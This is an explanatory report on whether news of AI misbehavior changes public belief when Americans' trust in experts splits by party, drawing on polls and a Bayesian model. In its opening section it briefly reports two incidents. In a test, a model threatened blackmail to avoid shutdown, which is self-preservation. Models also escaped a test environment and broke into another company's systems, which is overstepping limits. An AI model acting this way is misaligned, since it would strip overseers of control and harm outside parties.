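# Do AI misbehavior incidents change public belief when trust in experts is divided by party?

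## What would it mean for an AI incident to change public belief?

An AI incident is a case where an artificial intelligence system behaves in a way its makers did not want, sometimes harming others. Since 2025, AI companies and outside evaluators have reported several incidents that drew wide attention. Few people can inspect an AI model (the trained program behind a chatbot or an automated assistant) themselves, so they depend on experts to tell them what it did and what that means. Americans disagree by party about which experts to trust, so these reports may not persuade everyone that the technology is risky.

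Trust is polarized when the parties differ widely in how far they trust the same experts. Trust can be low without being polarized, as it would be if 30% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans trusted AI companies. Where trust is polarized, a report of AI misbehavior might persuade both parties, leave both unmoved, or push them further apart. People often confuse these possibilities, partly because "the public changed its mind" can mean several different things.

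### Tests and field incidents

A test finding is misbehavior that a company or evaluator provoked or observed in a controlled test. In the best-known example, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the model Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional executive's affair to prevent its own shutdown. A field incident is misbehavior that affected people or systems outside the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That attack began inside a test, but it counts as a field incident because it affected another company's servers.

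Either kind can become a visible incident, meaning an episode of AI misbehavior that reaches the general public through news or official reports. For example, a blackmail rate published in a technical document starts as a test finding and becomes a visible incident when newspapers report it.

Tests and real incidents differ as evidence. Anthropic explained in *Agentic Misalignment*, its longer account of the blackmail tests, that it had built scenarios in which harmful acts were the model's only way to reach its goals, and that it knew of no such behavior in real use. A reader can accept all of that and conclude that the danger exists only in contrived setups. A reader can't dismiss a break-in at a real company as contrived, but can still blame careless staff.

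The likelihood ratio measures how much a report should change someone's belief in a claim. It is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. If someone thinks AI companies would publish alarming findings just as readily whether or not their models were dangerous, the ratio for that person is 1, and the finding should not change their belief. A disclosure against interest, which is a report that appears to harm the person or organization making it, can have a higher ratio because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing story about itself. But a cynic may see the same disclosure as advertising.

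### Belief, concern, policy support and salience

Belief is what people think is true, for example that a model can act against its operator's instructions. Concern is how much that worries them. Policy support is what they want government to do about it, and salience is how high they rank the issue against others. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish what people think, what they feel and how they act, and warn that one does not translate directly into another. In the 189 opinion studies they examined, 88% of the questions concerned thoughts and judgments, 7% behavior and 4% feelings.

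The clearest demonstration that one can change without the others comes from research on immigration. Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in the country. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, ran seven survey experiments to see whether correcting this error would change related attitudes. People accepted the correction, but their views on immigration did not consistently change. In one experiment, according to the political science website Good Authority, estimates of the foreign-born population fell by 6 points among people who saw the right figure and by 11 points among those whose own guess the researchers explicitly corrected. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) found the same muted effect with facts about Mexican immigrants' use of welfare. They suggest that some people accept the new fact but keep the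 old attitude by revising their idea of what an acceptable immigrant is. They call the evidence for this suggestive, which seems right.

People could respond to AI incidents in the same way. Suppose someone who thought models could never leave a test environment reads about the Hugging Face incident and concedes that they can. She then decides that an occasional escape is tolerable as long as security staff catch it, so she wants no more regulation than before. A pollster who asked only about regulation would record that the incident had no effect on her, even though it changed her belief about what models can do.

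American opinion on AI in late 2026 shows how much these measures can differ, with high concern and support for regulation but low salience. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported a September poll by the research center AP-NORC in which 64% of adults held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 66% wanted more regulation, including majorities in both parties. But in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a running series that asks Americans to name the country's top problem in their own words, no more than 1% named the advance of computers or technology in any month from April through September 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quoted the Republican pollster Brent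 Buchanan, who found after the November midterms that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Yet when his firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers.

This is all consistent, because a person can be quite worried about AI and still answer "inflation" when an interviewer asks for the country's biggest problem. But two journalists could write opposite stories about the same incident, each citing a sound poll.

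### Four outcomes

Suppose pollsters ask members of two parties, before and after a visible incident, whether advanced AI systems could act against their makers' wishes. In this invented example, 60% of Party A and 40% of Party B agree before the incident.

| Outcome | Party A | Party B | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60% → 60% | 40% → 40% | 20 → 20 points |
| Parallel updating | 60% → 66% | 40% → 46% | 20 → 20 points |
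| Divergence without backlash | 60% → 72% | 40% → 43% | 20 → 29 points |
| Backlash in Party B | 60% → 66% | 40% → 34% | 20 → 32 points |

Parallel updating means groups with different initial beliefs move in the same direction by similar amounts after seeing the same evidence. Divergence means the gap between groups widens, even if no group moves against the evidence. Backlash, which some researchers call the backfire effect, means people move away from what the evidence supports.

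The last two rows are easy to confuse because their final gaps are almost the same size, and either could appear under the headline "AI incident deepens partisan divide." In the third row, both parties became more convinced, Party A much more so. In the fourth, Party B became less convinced. Someone deciding whether to publicize an incident would want to know which of these had occurred, and could not learn that from the size of the gap. Backlash can also happen without the gap growing. If both parties dropped five points, both would have moved against the evidence and the gap would stay at 20.

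In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Coppock (2021) argues that persuasion usually takes the form of parallel updating, in which both parties move in the same direction by similar amounts and end up as far apart as they began. "Similar" is a somewhat loose term. In one experiment Coppock describes, people read a newspaper op-ed by Senator Rand Paul in favor of a flat tax. On a seven-point scale, support rose by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats in a sample recruited online. Coppock counts this as parallel, with mild differences in size. But Republicans liked the flat tax better to begin with, so the gap between the parties grew by about 0.6 points, and someone interested mainly in polarization could fairly call that divergence. The line between parallel updating and divergence is therefore partly a matter of judgment. Backlash is more clearly defined,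 because it requires a group to move away from the position being argued for.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, define it formally. For a report that supports a claim, their definition comes to this. Let Y(report) be how strongly a given person would endorse the claim after reading the report, and Y(control) how strongly the same person would endorse it without reading anything. The effect of the report on that person is

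τ = Y(report) − Y(control)

and the person backlashes if τ is less than zero. The trouble is that nobody can observe both quantities for one person, who either has read the report or hasn't. Researchers therefore compare averages between groups, and this makes the evidence lopsided. If the average effect in a group is clearly negative, at least some members must have backlashed. If the average is positive, some may have backlashed anyway. Thirty people in a hundred could become more convinced and ten less convinced, and the average would still point upward. So when researchers report no backlash, they mean none on average in the groups they examined.

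### Cues and focusing events

Outside the laboratory, people often hear about an incident and politicians' reactions to it at the same time. A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders about which side of an issue its supporters should take. Coppock distinguishes such cues from persuasive information, meaning facts and arguments, because the two work differently. Learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support for it among Republican voters and lowers it among Democrats. If one party's leaders called for a crackdown after an AI incident and the other party's voters then turned against regulation, the shift would look like backlash in a poll. But those voters might have accepted every fact about the incident and responded only to who was calling for the crackdown.

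Cues from politicians need not divide voters by party. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, a House Democrat and a House Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger, according to the news account *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A voter who noticed the bill would have had no obvious partisan reason to take one side.

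The bill also illustrates what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that draws public and official attention to a problem. Field incidents are better candidates than test findings, since a simulation harms nobody. A focusing event primarily affects an issue's salience. It can move the issue up the agenda in Congress without changing most people's beliefs, and it can draw official attention without much public attention.

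### Polls, panels and experiments

Most evidence on public reactions to AI incidents comes from polls, each with a new sample of people. Two polls with the same question can show that opinion changed between two dates, but not why. In Navigator Research's polling, support for more regulation rose 6 points between December 2025 and October 2026. The Hugging Face attack happened in that period, but so did most of an election campaign, and people had ten more months of using AI at work and reading about data centers.

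Sampling error is a further problem, and it is larger for gaps between parties than for totals. The AP-NORC poll had 2,140 respondents and a margin of error of 2.9 points. The margin for a change between two such polls is about 4 points. If each party supplies two-fifths of the sample, the margin is about 6.5 points for a change within one party and about 9 for a change in the gap between parties. Even with two good national polls, researchers could not reliably distinguish Party B's 3-point rise or 6-point fall in the table above from no change.

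A panel reinterviews the same people, so unlike repeated polls, it can show who changed their views. If a tenth of Republicans grew more worried and another tenth grew less worried, two separate polls would show no change, but a panel would show both shifts. A panel does not show what caused the shifts either, because everyone in it lived through the same months and the same news. AP-NORC also uses "panel" for the standing pool of recruited respondents from which it draws its samples, but one survey of that pool is still a single poll.

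Survey experiments can show whether a piece of information causes people to change their answers, because researchers decide at random who sees it and then ask everyone the same questions. In the flat-tax experiment, Senator Paul's op-ed was the only systematic difference between readers and non-readers, so any difference in their average answers beyond sampling noise must come from it. Guess and Coppock also surveyed people before the experiment, so they knew each person's initial views and could separately check the people most likely to resist the information.

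Experiments have their own weaknesses. Their effects are usually small, about five percentage points by Coppock's estimate, and only a third to a half of the effect remains after ten days. A survey experiment also tests a paragraph or video seen once by someone paid to read or watch it. It leaves out the weeks of news coverage, arguments with relatives and statements by politicians that follow a real incident. If the incident is already famous, the comparison group has heard about it too, so the experiment measures only the effect of a reminder. An experiment can therefore show that a description of an incident changes people's beliefs, but it provides little evidence of how the incident itself affected the country.

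The best evidence would come from a long-running panel that was already in place when an incident happened and included experiments. No such panel was in place. As of January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no survey that tracked American attitudes to AI over time. Germany had an unusually good one, which questioned a thousand people a month, but it ran from 2020 to 2024 and ended before the incidents began.

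Most of the available data come from the United States, which is an unusual place to study this question. In the surveys collected in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country, compared with an average of 54% and a figure of 81% in Singapore. The United States also has two dominant parties, so when one party's leaders take a position, they also send a signal to the other party's supporters. That signal is less clear in a country with six parties and a coalition government. Even a firm result about Democrats and Republicans would therefore be weak evidence of how Singaporeans or Germans would respond to the same news.

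## Which experts on AI do Americans trust, and how far do the parties differ?

Most research on polarized trust in experts is about scientists, whom Republicans and Democrats trust at very different rates. But recent reports of AI misbehavior have come mainly from AI companies and from outside groups that test their models, and most people hear about these reports from journalists. Distrust of any of these sources can be partisan, meaning that it is much more common in one party than in the other, or shared, meaning that most people in both parties lack trust in the source. It can also be both, as it would be if 30% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats trusted a company.

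### Scientists

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. In October 2025, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount, according to Kennedy and Kikuchi's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (2026). The gap was much narrower before the COVID-19 pandemic. In January 2019, 82% of Republicans had that much confidence, fewer than 10 points below Democrats. The Republican figure rose to 85% in April 2020, fell to 63% by December 2021 and has stayed within three points of that since. The Democratic figure stayed between 86% and 91% throughout. The wider gap has lasted through most of Joe Biden's presidency and into Donald Trump's second term, so it doesn't simply reflect which party is in power.

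Gallup asks people how much confidence they have in science as an institution and counts only those who answer "a great deal" or "quite a lot." Between 1975 and 2021, that share fell from 72% to 45% among Republicans and rose from 67% to 79% among Democrats, according to Gallup's *Democratic, Republican Confidence in Science Diverges* (2021). Among all adults, it was 61% in June 2025, according to Gallup's *Democrats' Confidence in U.S. Institutions Sinks to New Low*. Gallup left science off its list in 2026. Pew's 2025 figure for all adults was higher, at 77%, but most of those people chose "a fair amount," a milder answer than Gallup counts. In *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States*, Schulman, Druckman and colleagues (2026) point out that overall trust has been stable and high for half a century, even as a Republican lead turned into a large Democratic one.

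The cutoff also affects which party seems to have changed. The Shorenstein Center's *CHIP50 Report #115* (2025), based on a recurring academic survey, found that the share of people with high trust in scientists fell from 54% to 26% among Republicans and from 67% to 50% among Democrats between 2020 and 2025. In Pew's data, the share of Democrats with at least a fair amount of trust hardly changed. Both results can be right if many Democrats went from high to moderate trust, since Pew would still count them. Scientists have probably lost strong supporters in both parties, but more among Republicans.

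About two-thirds of Republicans still have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, whereas only 37% of all Americans have that much confidence in business leaders. But Kennedy and Kikuchi found that only 15% of Republicans with a college degree and 13% of those without one have a great deal of confidence in scientists, compared with 56% of Democrats with a degree and 37% of those without.

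### Scientists who work on AI

The partisan divide over scientists mostly disappears when the scientists work on AI. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used national surveys to compare attitudes to AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents rated each group from 1 to 5 on 13 items, such as whether its members are competent, share the respondent's values or cut corners. Higher scores are more favorable.

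Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did in 2023. For scientists in general, the difference was 0.85 points in February 2025. For AI scientists, it was 0.28, down from 0.48 a year earlier. Ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in ratings of climate scientists but only 2% in the latest ratings of AI scientists. It also predicted whether people supported federal funding for climate science and for science in general, but not for AI research.

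AI scientists got the lowest ratings of the three groups. Walter and colleagues trace this to perceived prudence, particularly a belief that AI research causes unintended consequences, where AI scientists got their lowest score, 2.33. This explanation seems incomplete, because scientists in general also scored rather low on that item, at 2.85, and the two groups differed most in trustworthiness, where scientists in general scored 3.56 and AI scientists 2.97. The difference in competence was only 0.26 points, so people apparently accept that AI scientists know their subject but doubt whether they can be trusted with it.

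These results call for caution because the phrase "AI scientists" might make one respondent think of a professor and another of an engineer at OpenAI. The surveys' comparison is also by ideology, which overlaps with party but isn't the same. The last of these surveys came before the blackmail tests and the attack on Hugging Face. Dror Walter, the lead author, told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025), which ran the surveys, that AI had not become politicized in the United States, "at least not yet."

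*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result from a later survey, which questioned 2,519 adults in October 2025 for the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The parties differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, but they rated AI's risk to society similarly. Asked how risky AI would be for society, 49% of Democrats, 50% of independents and 47% of Republicans chose one of the top two of five answers.

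Eom and colleagues also scored respondents on how far they accept science as a source of knowledge and guidance. Of those with high scores, 48% rated AI as highly risky for society, compared with 53% of those with low scores. People who distrust scientists seem to be at least as worried about AI as everyone else, although they tend to doubt the danger of climate change. One possible reason is that prominent AI researchers publicly disagree about how dangerous the technology is, so trusting them doesn't commit anyone to a particular view.

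### AI companies

Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 and found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic is itself an AI company, but it is unlikely to have invented a result that reflects badly on its own industry.

Anthropic gave no party breakdown for this question, but one party can't account for all the missing trust. Suppose Republicans made up 40% of the sample. Even if the 15% of people who trusted AI companies were all Republicans, only 38% of Republicans would trust them. The same limit would apply to Democrats if they made up 40%, so most people in both parties must lack this kind of trust.

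Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found similar doubts in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack. In that poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all, and 24% had some or a lot. The 24% is not comparable with Anthropic's 15% from a year earlier, because Anthropic asked about letting companies make decisions, while Quinnipiac asked about trust in their leaders and offered "some" as an answer.

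The wording of a question can even change which institution people trust less. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), from the polling firm Morning Consult, found that Americans trusted AI companies more than the federal government to use AI responsibly. In Anthropic's survey, respondents trusted the government slightly more than companies to make decisions about AI. Morning Consult also asks whether individual AI brands can be trusted to do the right thing, and on average more people say yes than no. But someone may like a product such as Gemini and still not want Google to set the rules.

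None of these questions measures whether people would believe a company that reported its own model's misbehavior. Someone who doesn't trust OpenAI to make decisions about AI might still believe its admission that its models broke into another company. Low trust in companies is therefore weaker evidence about how the public receives incident reports than it first appears.

Gallup publishes party figures for "large technology companies" but not for AI companies in particular. In June 2026, 29% of Republicans, 19% of independents and 13% of Democrats had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies (Gallup, 2026). The gap in percentage points was wider for low confidence, with 53% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans having very little or none.

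The partisan gap in trust in AI companies seems to be recent. According to the Washington Times (2026) report on the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of corporate reputations, the parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but Democrats had since turned against them. Morning Consult measures net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. Laughlin reports that average net trust in ten leading AI brands fell among Democrats from above 12 points in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while it held near 18 among Republicans. That was the widest gap Morning Consult had recorded.

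Republicans have doubts too. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), they were the political group most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but the share who did fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any group. OpenAI is part of both corporate America and Silicon Valley, and the size and even the direction of the party gap depend on which term a pollster uses. In Morning Consult's *How Trust in America's Institutions Is Shifting in 2025* (2025), Republicans were 15 points more likely than Democrats to trust corporate America, but Democrats were 4 points more likely to trust Silicon Valley.

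Distrust of AI companies is also less common in many other countries. Morning Consult found that ChatGPT's net trust score was 18 in the United States, 22 in Germany and 73 in India, but 11 in Britain.

### The federal government

Trust in the federal government depends heavily on who runs it. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reported that in 2024, under Biden, 72% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal agencies. In 2026, under Trump, the figures were 41% and 49%, so a Democratic lead of 46 points had become a Republican lead of 8. The agencies had also changed, so some people may have been responding to what they did as well as to who was in charge. But such large shifts in opposite directions are hard to explain without the change of president. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*, a report on the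 June 2026 survey, likewise concluded that Americans' confidence in institutions varies with who holds political power.

The same reversal has occurred in views of AI policy. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more likely than Republicans to doubt that the government could regulate AI effectively. In a 2026 CBS News poll, two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. Most Democrats and independents were skeptical, and Republicans were split. Democrats would therefore probably doubt a federal warning about a dangerous model more in 2026 than they would have in 2024.

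### Which distrust is partisan, and which is shared?

The table compares the two parties' trust in six kinds of messenger. The surveys count different answers as trust, so comparing the parties within a row is more useful than comparing rows.

| Messenger | Survey | Answers counted as trust | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Kennedy and Kikuchi, October 2025 | Great deal or fair amount | 65% | 90% |
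| Higher education | Gallup, June 2026 | Great deal or quite a lot | 23% | 50% |
| Federal agencies | AP-NORC, 2026 | Great deal or quite a bit | 49% | 41% |
| Large technology companies | Gallup, June 2026 | Great deal or quite a lot | 29% | 13% |
| Newspapers | Gallup, June 2026 | Great deal or quite a lot | 10% | 23% |
| Television news | Gallup, June 2026 | Great deal or quite a lot | 7% | 17% |

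Distrust of scientists and universities is mainly partisan. Both parties distrust newspapers and television news, Republicans somewhat more than Democrats. Both also distrust large technology companies, but Democrats distrust them more. The small partisan gap in trust of federal agencies isn't reassuring, given how it arose.

Americans' trust in scientists is polarized by party, but their trust in the companies that have disclosed AI incidents is much less so. The gaps also run in opposite directions, so Republicans will probably be more suspicious than Democrats of a university professor who warns about AI, and less suspicious of a technology company that does.

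### Outside evaluators and government testers

Several organizations test AI models but don't sell them, so they can report misbehavior without a product or a developer's reputation to protect. METR, an American nonprofit, measures how well models can carry out long tasks on their own. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute are government bodies. The survey questions discussed above cover broad categories of people and institutions, so they provide only indirect evidence about trust in these organizations.

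The closest figure comes from Anthropic's survey, in which 43% of respondents trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI. That was nearly three times the share who trusted AI companies to do so, which suggests that outside evaluators start with more public trust than the companies. But the 43% could hide a large partisan gap. If the parties were equal in size and political independents matched the average, the overall figure would be the same whether trust was 43% in each party or 58% among Democrats and 28% among Republicans.

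There is more evidence on whether people want outside testing. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, found majorities in favor of testing by independent experts. AIPI (2026), which polls Americans on AI policy, asked about having government experts test the most advanced models for national security risks before release. But support for testing doesn't show that people would trust the testers. A Democrat could favor government testing in principle and still doubt whatever the Trump administration's testers reported.

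Surveys about other technical agencies suggest this doubt might be limited. In YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), the share of Americans who rated NASA trustworthy was 41 points higher than the share who rated it untrustworthy. The margin was 34 points for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the weather service. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans More Confident in Career Scientists at U.S. Health Agencies Than Leaders* (2026) found that people had significantly more confidence in information from career scientists than from the agencies' leaders. Government AI testers might benefit from the same distinction if the public saw them as career scientists. However, NASA has had decades to build its reputation, and probably few people have heard of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

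In Morning Consult's spring 2026 surveys, Laughlin reported, 73% of adults had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic, a major AI company. Presumably even fewer have a settled view of METR. When a group like that reports an incident, readers will have to rely largely on how a journalist describes the group. An article could accurately attribute a Commerce Department finding to "government scientists" or to "the Trump administration," and the same Democrat might well believe the finding in the first case and doubt it in the second.

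## How can the same report move two people by different amounts?

Two people can read the same report about an AI model, understand it the same way and still change their minds by different amounts, because they disagree about whether the company that published it is honest. Some of these differences follow from ordinary probability, although psychologists have often treated them as a sign of bias. A small probability model shows how large they can get.

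### A source that may be dishonest

Maria and Tom both think there is a 30% chance that advanced AI models would act against their makers' wishes in real use. An AI company then reports that one of its models did something like this. Maria puts the chance that the company is honest at 80%, and Tom puts it at 20%. We call this probability trust, or t.

An honest company would publish such a report with probability a if the danger is real and b if it isn't. For a dishonest company, the probabilities are c and d. The likelihood ratio of the report is then

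[t·a + (1−t)·c] / [t·b + (1−t)·d]

The top line is the chance of seeing the report if the danger is real, averaged over whether the company is honest or dishonest. The bottom line is the same chance if there is no danger. A reader who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies their initial odds of danger by this ratio.

Suppose a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, so an honest company is six times as likely to publish the report if the danger is real as if it is not. A dishonest company publishes whatever suits it, whether or not the danger is real, so c = d = 0.5. For Maria, the ratio is 0.58/0.18, or about 3.2, and her belief rises from 30% to 58%. For Tom, it is 0.52/0.42, or about 1.24, and his rises from 30% to 35%.

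Maria and Tom had agreed before the report, and both became more worried after it, but they ended up 23 points apart. If they stood for two parties, a pollster would record divergence without backlash. Neither made a mistake or wanted a particular answer. LMU Munich's *Polarization and disagreement* describes the general result that shared evidence can drive people apart when they differ only in how reliable they think its source is.

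If Maria had trusted the company as little as Tom did, both would have ended at 35% and no gap would have opened. Most people in both parties distrust AI companies, and this shared distrust weakens a company's report without dividing the parties over it.

The example also assumes that both readers start from the same belief. This is often unrealistic, because people who trust a source have usually accepted much of what it said before. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, researchers expected a message about scientists' agreement to work better on people who trusted climate scientists more. It didn't, apparently because those people's views were already more accurate and had less room to change. Likewise, in the model, if Maria had started at 95%, the report would have raised her belief by only 3 points, less than it raised Tom's.

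### When a report should backfire

Tom might think that dishonest companies hide real dangers and advertise imaginary ones, because a frightening product sounds powerful. Let c = 0.4 and d = 0.6, so that a dishonest company is more likely to publish an alarming report when there is no danger than when there is. Tom's ratio is now 0.88 and his belief falls from 30% to 27%. Maria shares his view of dishonest companies but trusts this one more, so her belief still rises to 55%. With these numbers, backlash is the correct response for anyone whose trust is below about 0.29.

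Backlash is justified only if Tom believes that a dishonest company would be more likely to publish alarming reports when the danger isn't real than when it is. Thinking that the company is biased is not enough. If he believed that a dishonest company would publish such reports 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real, his ratio would still be slightly above 1. The belief needed for backlash is a strong one, and probably rarer than the ordinary suspicion that companies say whatever helps them.

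Under Bayes' rule, if an alarming report would lower Tom's belief to 27%, the absence of a report must raise it, in this case to 32%. Someone who becomes less worried both when a company admits to a problem and when it has nothing to admit is not following the rule. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, give the example of a gambler who becomes more certain that a roulette wheel favors red whether the ball lands on red, black or green.

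### What the report does to trust

A report is also evidence about whoever made it. In the first version of the example, Tom considers the danger unlikely, so he thinks an honest company would have published the report with probability 0.25 and a dishonest one with probability 0.5. Because a dishonest company was more likely to publish it, Tom's trust falls from 0.20 to 0.11. Maria's falls too, from 0.80 to 0.67. A reader who already thought the danger was 90% likely would trust the company slightly more after reading the report.

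People seem to revise their belief in a claim and their trust in its source at the same time. In the experiments in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, participants rated sources as more reliable after the sources made claims they expected. They also became more confident of a claim when a reliable source made it and less confident when an unreliable source did. Over time, this can sustain disagreement between groups. In the computer simulations in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019), people judged sources partly by what they already believed, which stabilized the disagreement between groups even though nobody in the simulations wanted any conclusion to be true.

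Readers can also misjudge a report without favoring any conclusion. Cheng and Hsiaw (2022), in *Distrust in experts and the origins of disagreement*, propose that people "double-dip" by using a report to judge the expert's credibility and then using that revised judgment to weigh the same report. If Tom did this, he would first cut his trust to 0.11, then weigh the report with that lower figure and end at 32% instead of 35%. Maria would end at 51% instead of 58%. Both would learn too little from a surprising report, and each could attribute the result to doubts about the company that the report itself had caused.

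The damage to trust depends on the assumption that dishonest companies publish alarming reports quite often. Suppose instead that both readers think a dishonest company would rarely embarrass itself, so that c = d = 0.1. The same report then raises Tom's belief to 46% and his trust to 0.38, while Maria's belief rises to 68%. This is the argument for giving extra weight to a disclosure against interest. The report persuades both readers more under this assumption, but their beliefs still differ by 22 points.

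Corroboration, by contrast, can narrow the gap. In the first version, if an outside evaluator examined the company's records and vouched for its honesty, Maria's trust might be 0.9 and Tom's 0.7 when they weighed the report. Maria's belief would then rise to 64% and Tom's to 53%, and the gap would be about half what it was. These figures depend on the evaluator reassuring Tom much more than Maria. If the evaluator's word had multiplied both readers' odds that the company was honest by the same factor, Maria's trust would have reached 0.97 and the gap would have been 17 points. If Tom had also distrusted the evaluator, little would have changed.

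### Is it irrational to move apart?

Many psychologists have regarded it as irrational for two people to move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. Jern and colleagues worked out when this is true. If the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, and both people agree on how it depends, then one of them must have made a mistake if they move in opposite directions. But both can be reasoning correctly if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about, which for Maria and Tom is the company's honesty. When Jern and colleagues generated thousands of random cases with such an extra factor, two perfect reasoners moved in opposite directions in roughly 5% to 12% of them.

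The extra factor can be something other than trust. In a 1991 experiment that Jern and colleagues discuss, the psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power identical descriptions of a real breakdown that had ended safely. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became more certain that it was unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters might have expected breakdowns and judged a plant by whether it contained them, whereas opponents might have taken any breakdown as a sign of danger. They claim only that the results can't rule out this explanation. Similarly, when a company catches its AI model misbehaving in testing before release, one reader may conclude that the safeguards work and another that the model is dangerous.

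Jern and colleagues also ran an experiment that asked 417 people which of two classes of disease a fictional patient had. Participants saw a chart of how common each disease was, made a first judgment, and then saw two contradictory test results. For one group, the chart gave a good reason to dismiss the result that went against their first judgment, so they should have become more certain. A control group saw the same chart, but their test results named only a class of disease, which gave no reason to prefer either result. When the researchers pointed out that both tests couldn't be right, 43% of the first group became more certain, compared with 22% of the control group. Without that prompt, the most common response in the first group was to become less certain. The experiment shows that people can move the way the model predicts on a subject nobody feels strongly about, but it is weak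 evidence about politics, where people do have strong feelings.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst raises a more basic objection in *Rational Polarization*. Under the standard Bayesian rules, your present belief must equal the average of the beliefs you expect to hold later, weighted by how likely you think each one is. Tom satisfies this, since he didn't know beforehand whether the company would publish a report. But polarization is often predictable. People surrounded mostly by one political outlook can often guess which way their opinions will drift. Dorst argues that no difference in background beliefs or trust can make predictable polarization rational under the standard rules. He concludes that the rules are too strict, not that people are irrational. On this view, one surprising report of an AI incident can rationally separate Maria and Tom, but a steady, predictable drift apart over years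 of such reports needs another explanation.

### Motivated reasoning

The best-known alternative explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people process information in ways that favor the conclusion they want. The psychologist Ziva Kunda made the case for it in an influential 1990 review. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, writing for the Cultural Cognition Project, applies the idea to political groups. He argues that people weigh evidence so as to stay in agreement with the groups that matter to them, which he calls identity-protective cognition. This can make sense for an individual, because one voter's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but the voter could lose friends by disagreeing with their group.

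In the model, a wish to avoid the report's conclusion would change the likelihood ratio a person assigns to it. Tom might privately consider the company fairly honest but dislike the conclusion its report supports, perhaps because his friends regard worry about AI as hysterical. He would then treat the report as weaker evidence than he has reason to.

Kahan also expected people who are good at reasoning to be more biased, because they are better at explaining away unwelcome facts. The evidence for this is not strong. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand compared people's political beliefs with the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give, and found that more analytic thinkers came closer to the rule. In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found motivated reasoning among 504 British participants, but their results on reflective thinking also went against Kahan's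 prediction.

### Why the explanations are hard to tell apart

If Tom distrusts the company and follows Bayes' rule, his likelihood ratio is 1.24 and he ends at 35%. He would also end at 35% if he trusted the company as much as Maria does but shrank the ratio from 3.2 to 1.24 because he disliked the conclusion, so he would give a pollster the same answer in both cases. In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, Little (2021) proves that, under a common way of modeling motives, for every motivated reasoner there is a possible unbiased reasoner with different starting beliefs who would respond to any evidence in exactly the same way. Comparing how Democrats and Republicans respond to a report therefore can't show whether either group is biased. Asking Tom how much he trusts the company can't show whether he is biased either, since he may distrust it because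 he dislikes its conclusion.

Kahan draws a bolder conclusion from this kind of comparison. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Proof of ideologically motivated reasoning*, he describes an experiment in which people on both sides judged evidence by how well it suited their ideology, and he calls the result strong evidence of such reasoning. If Little is right, two groups of unbiased people with different starting beliefs would also produce that pattern.

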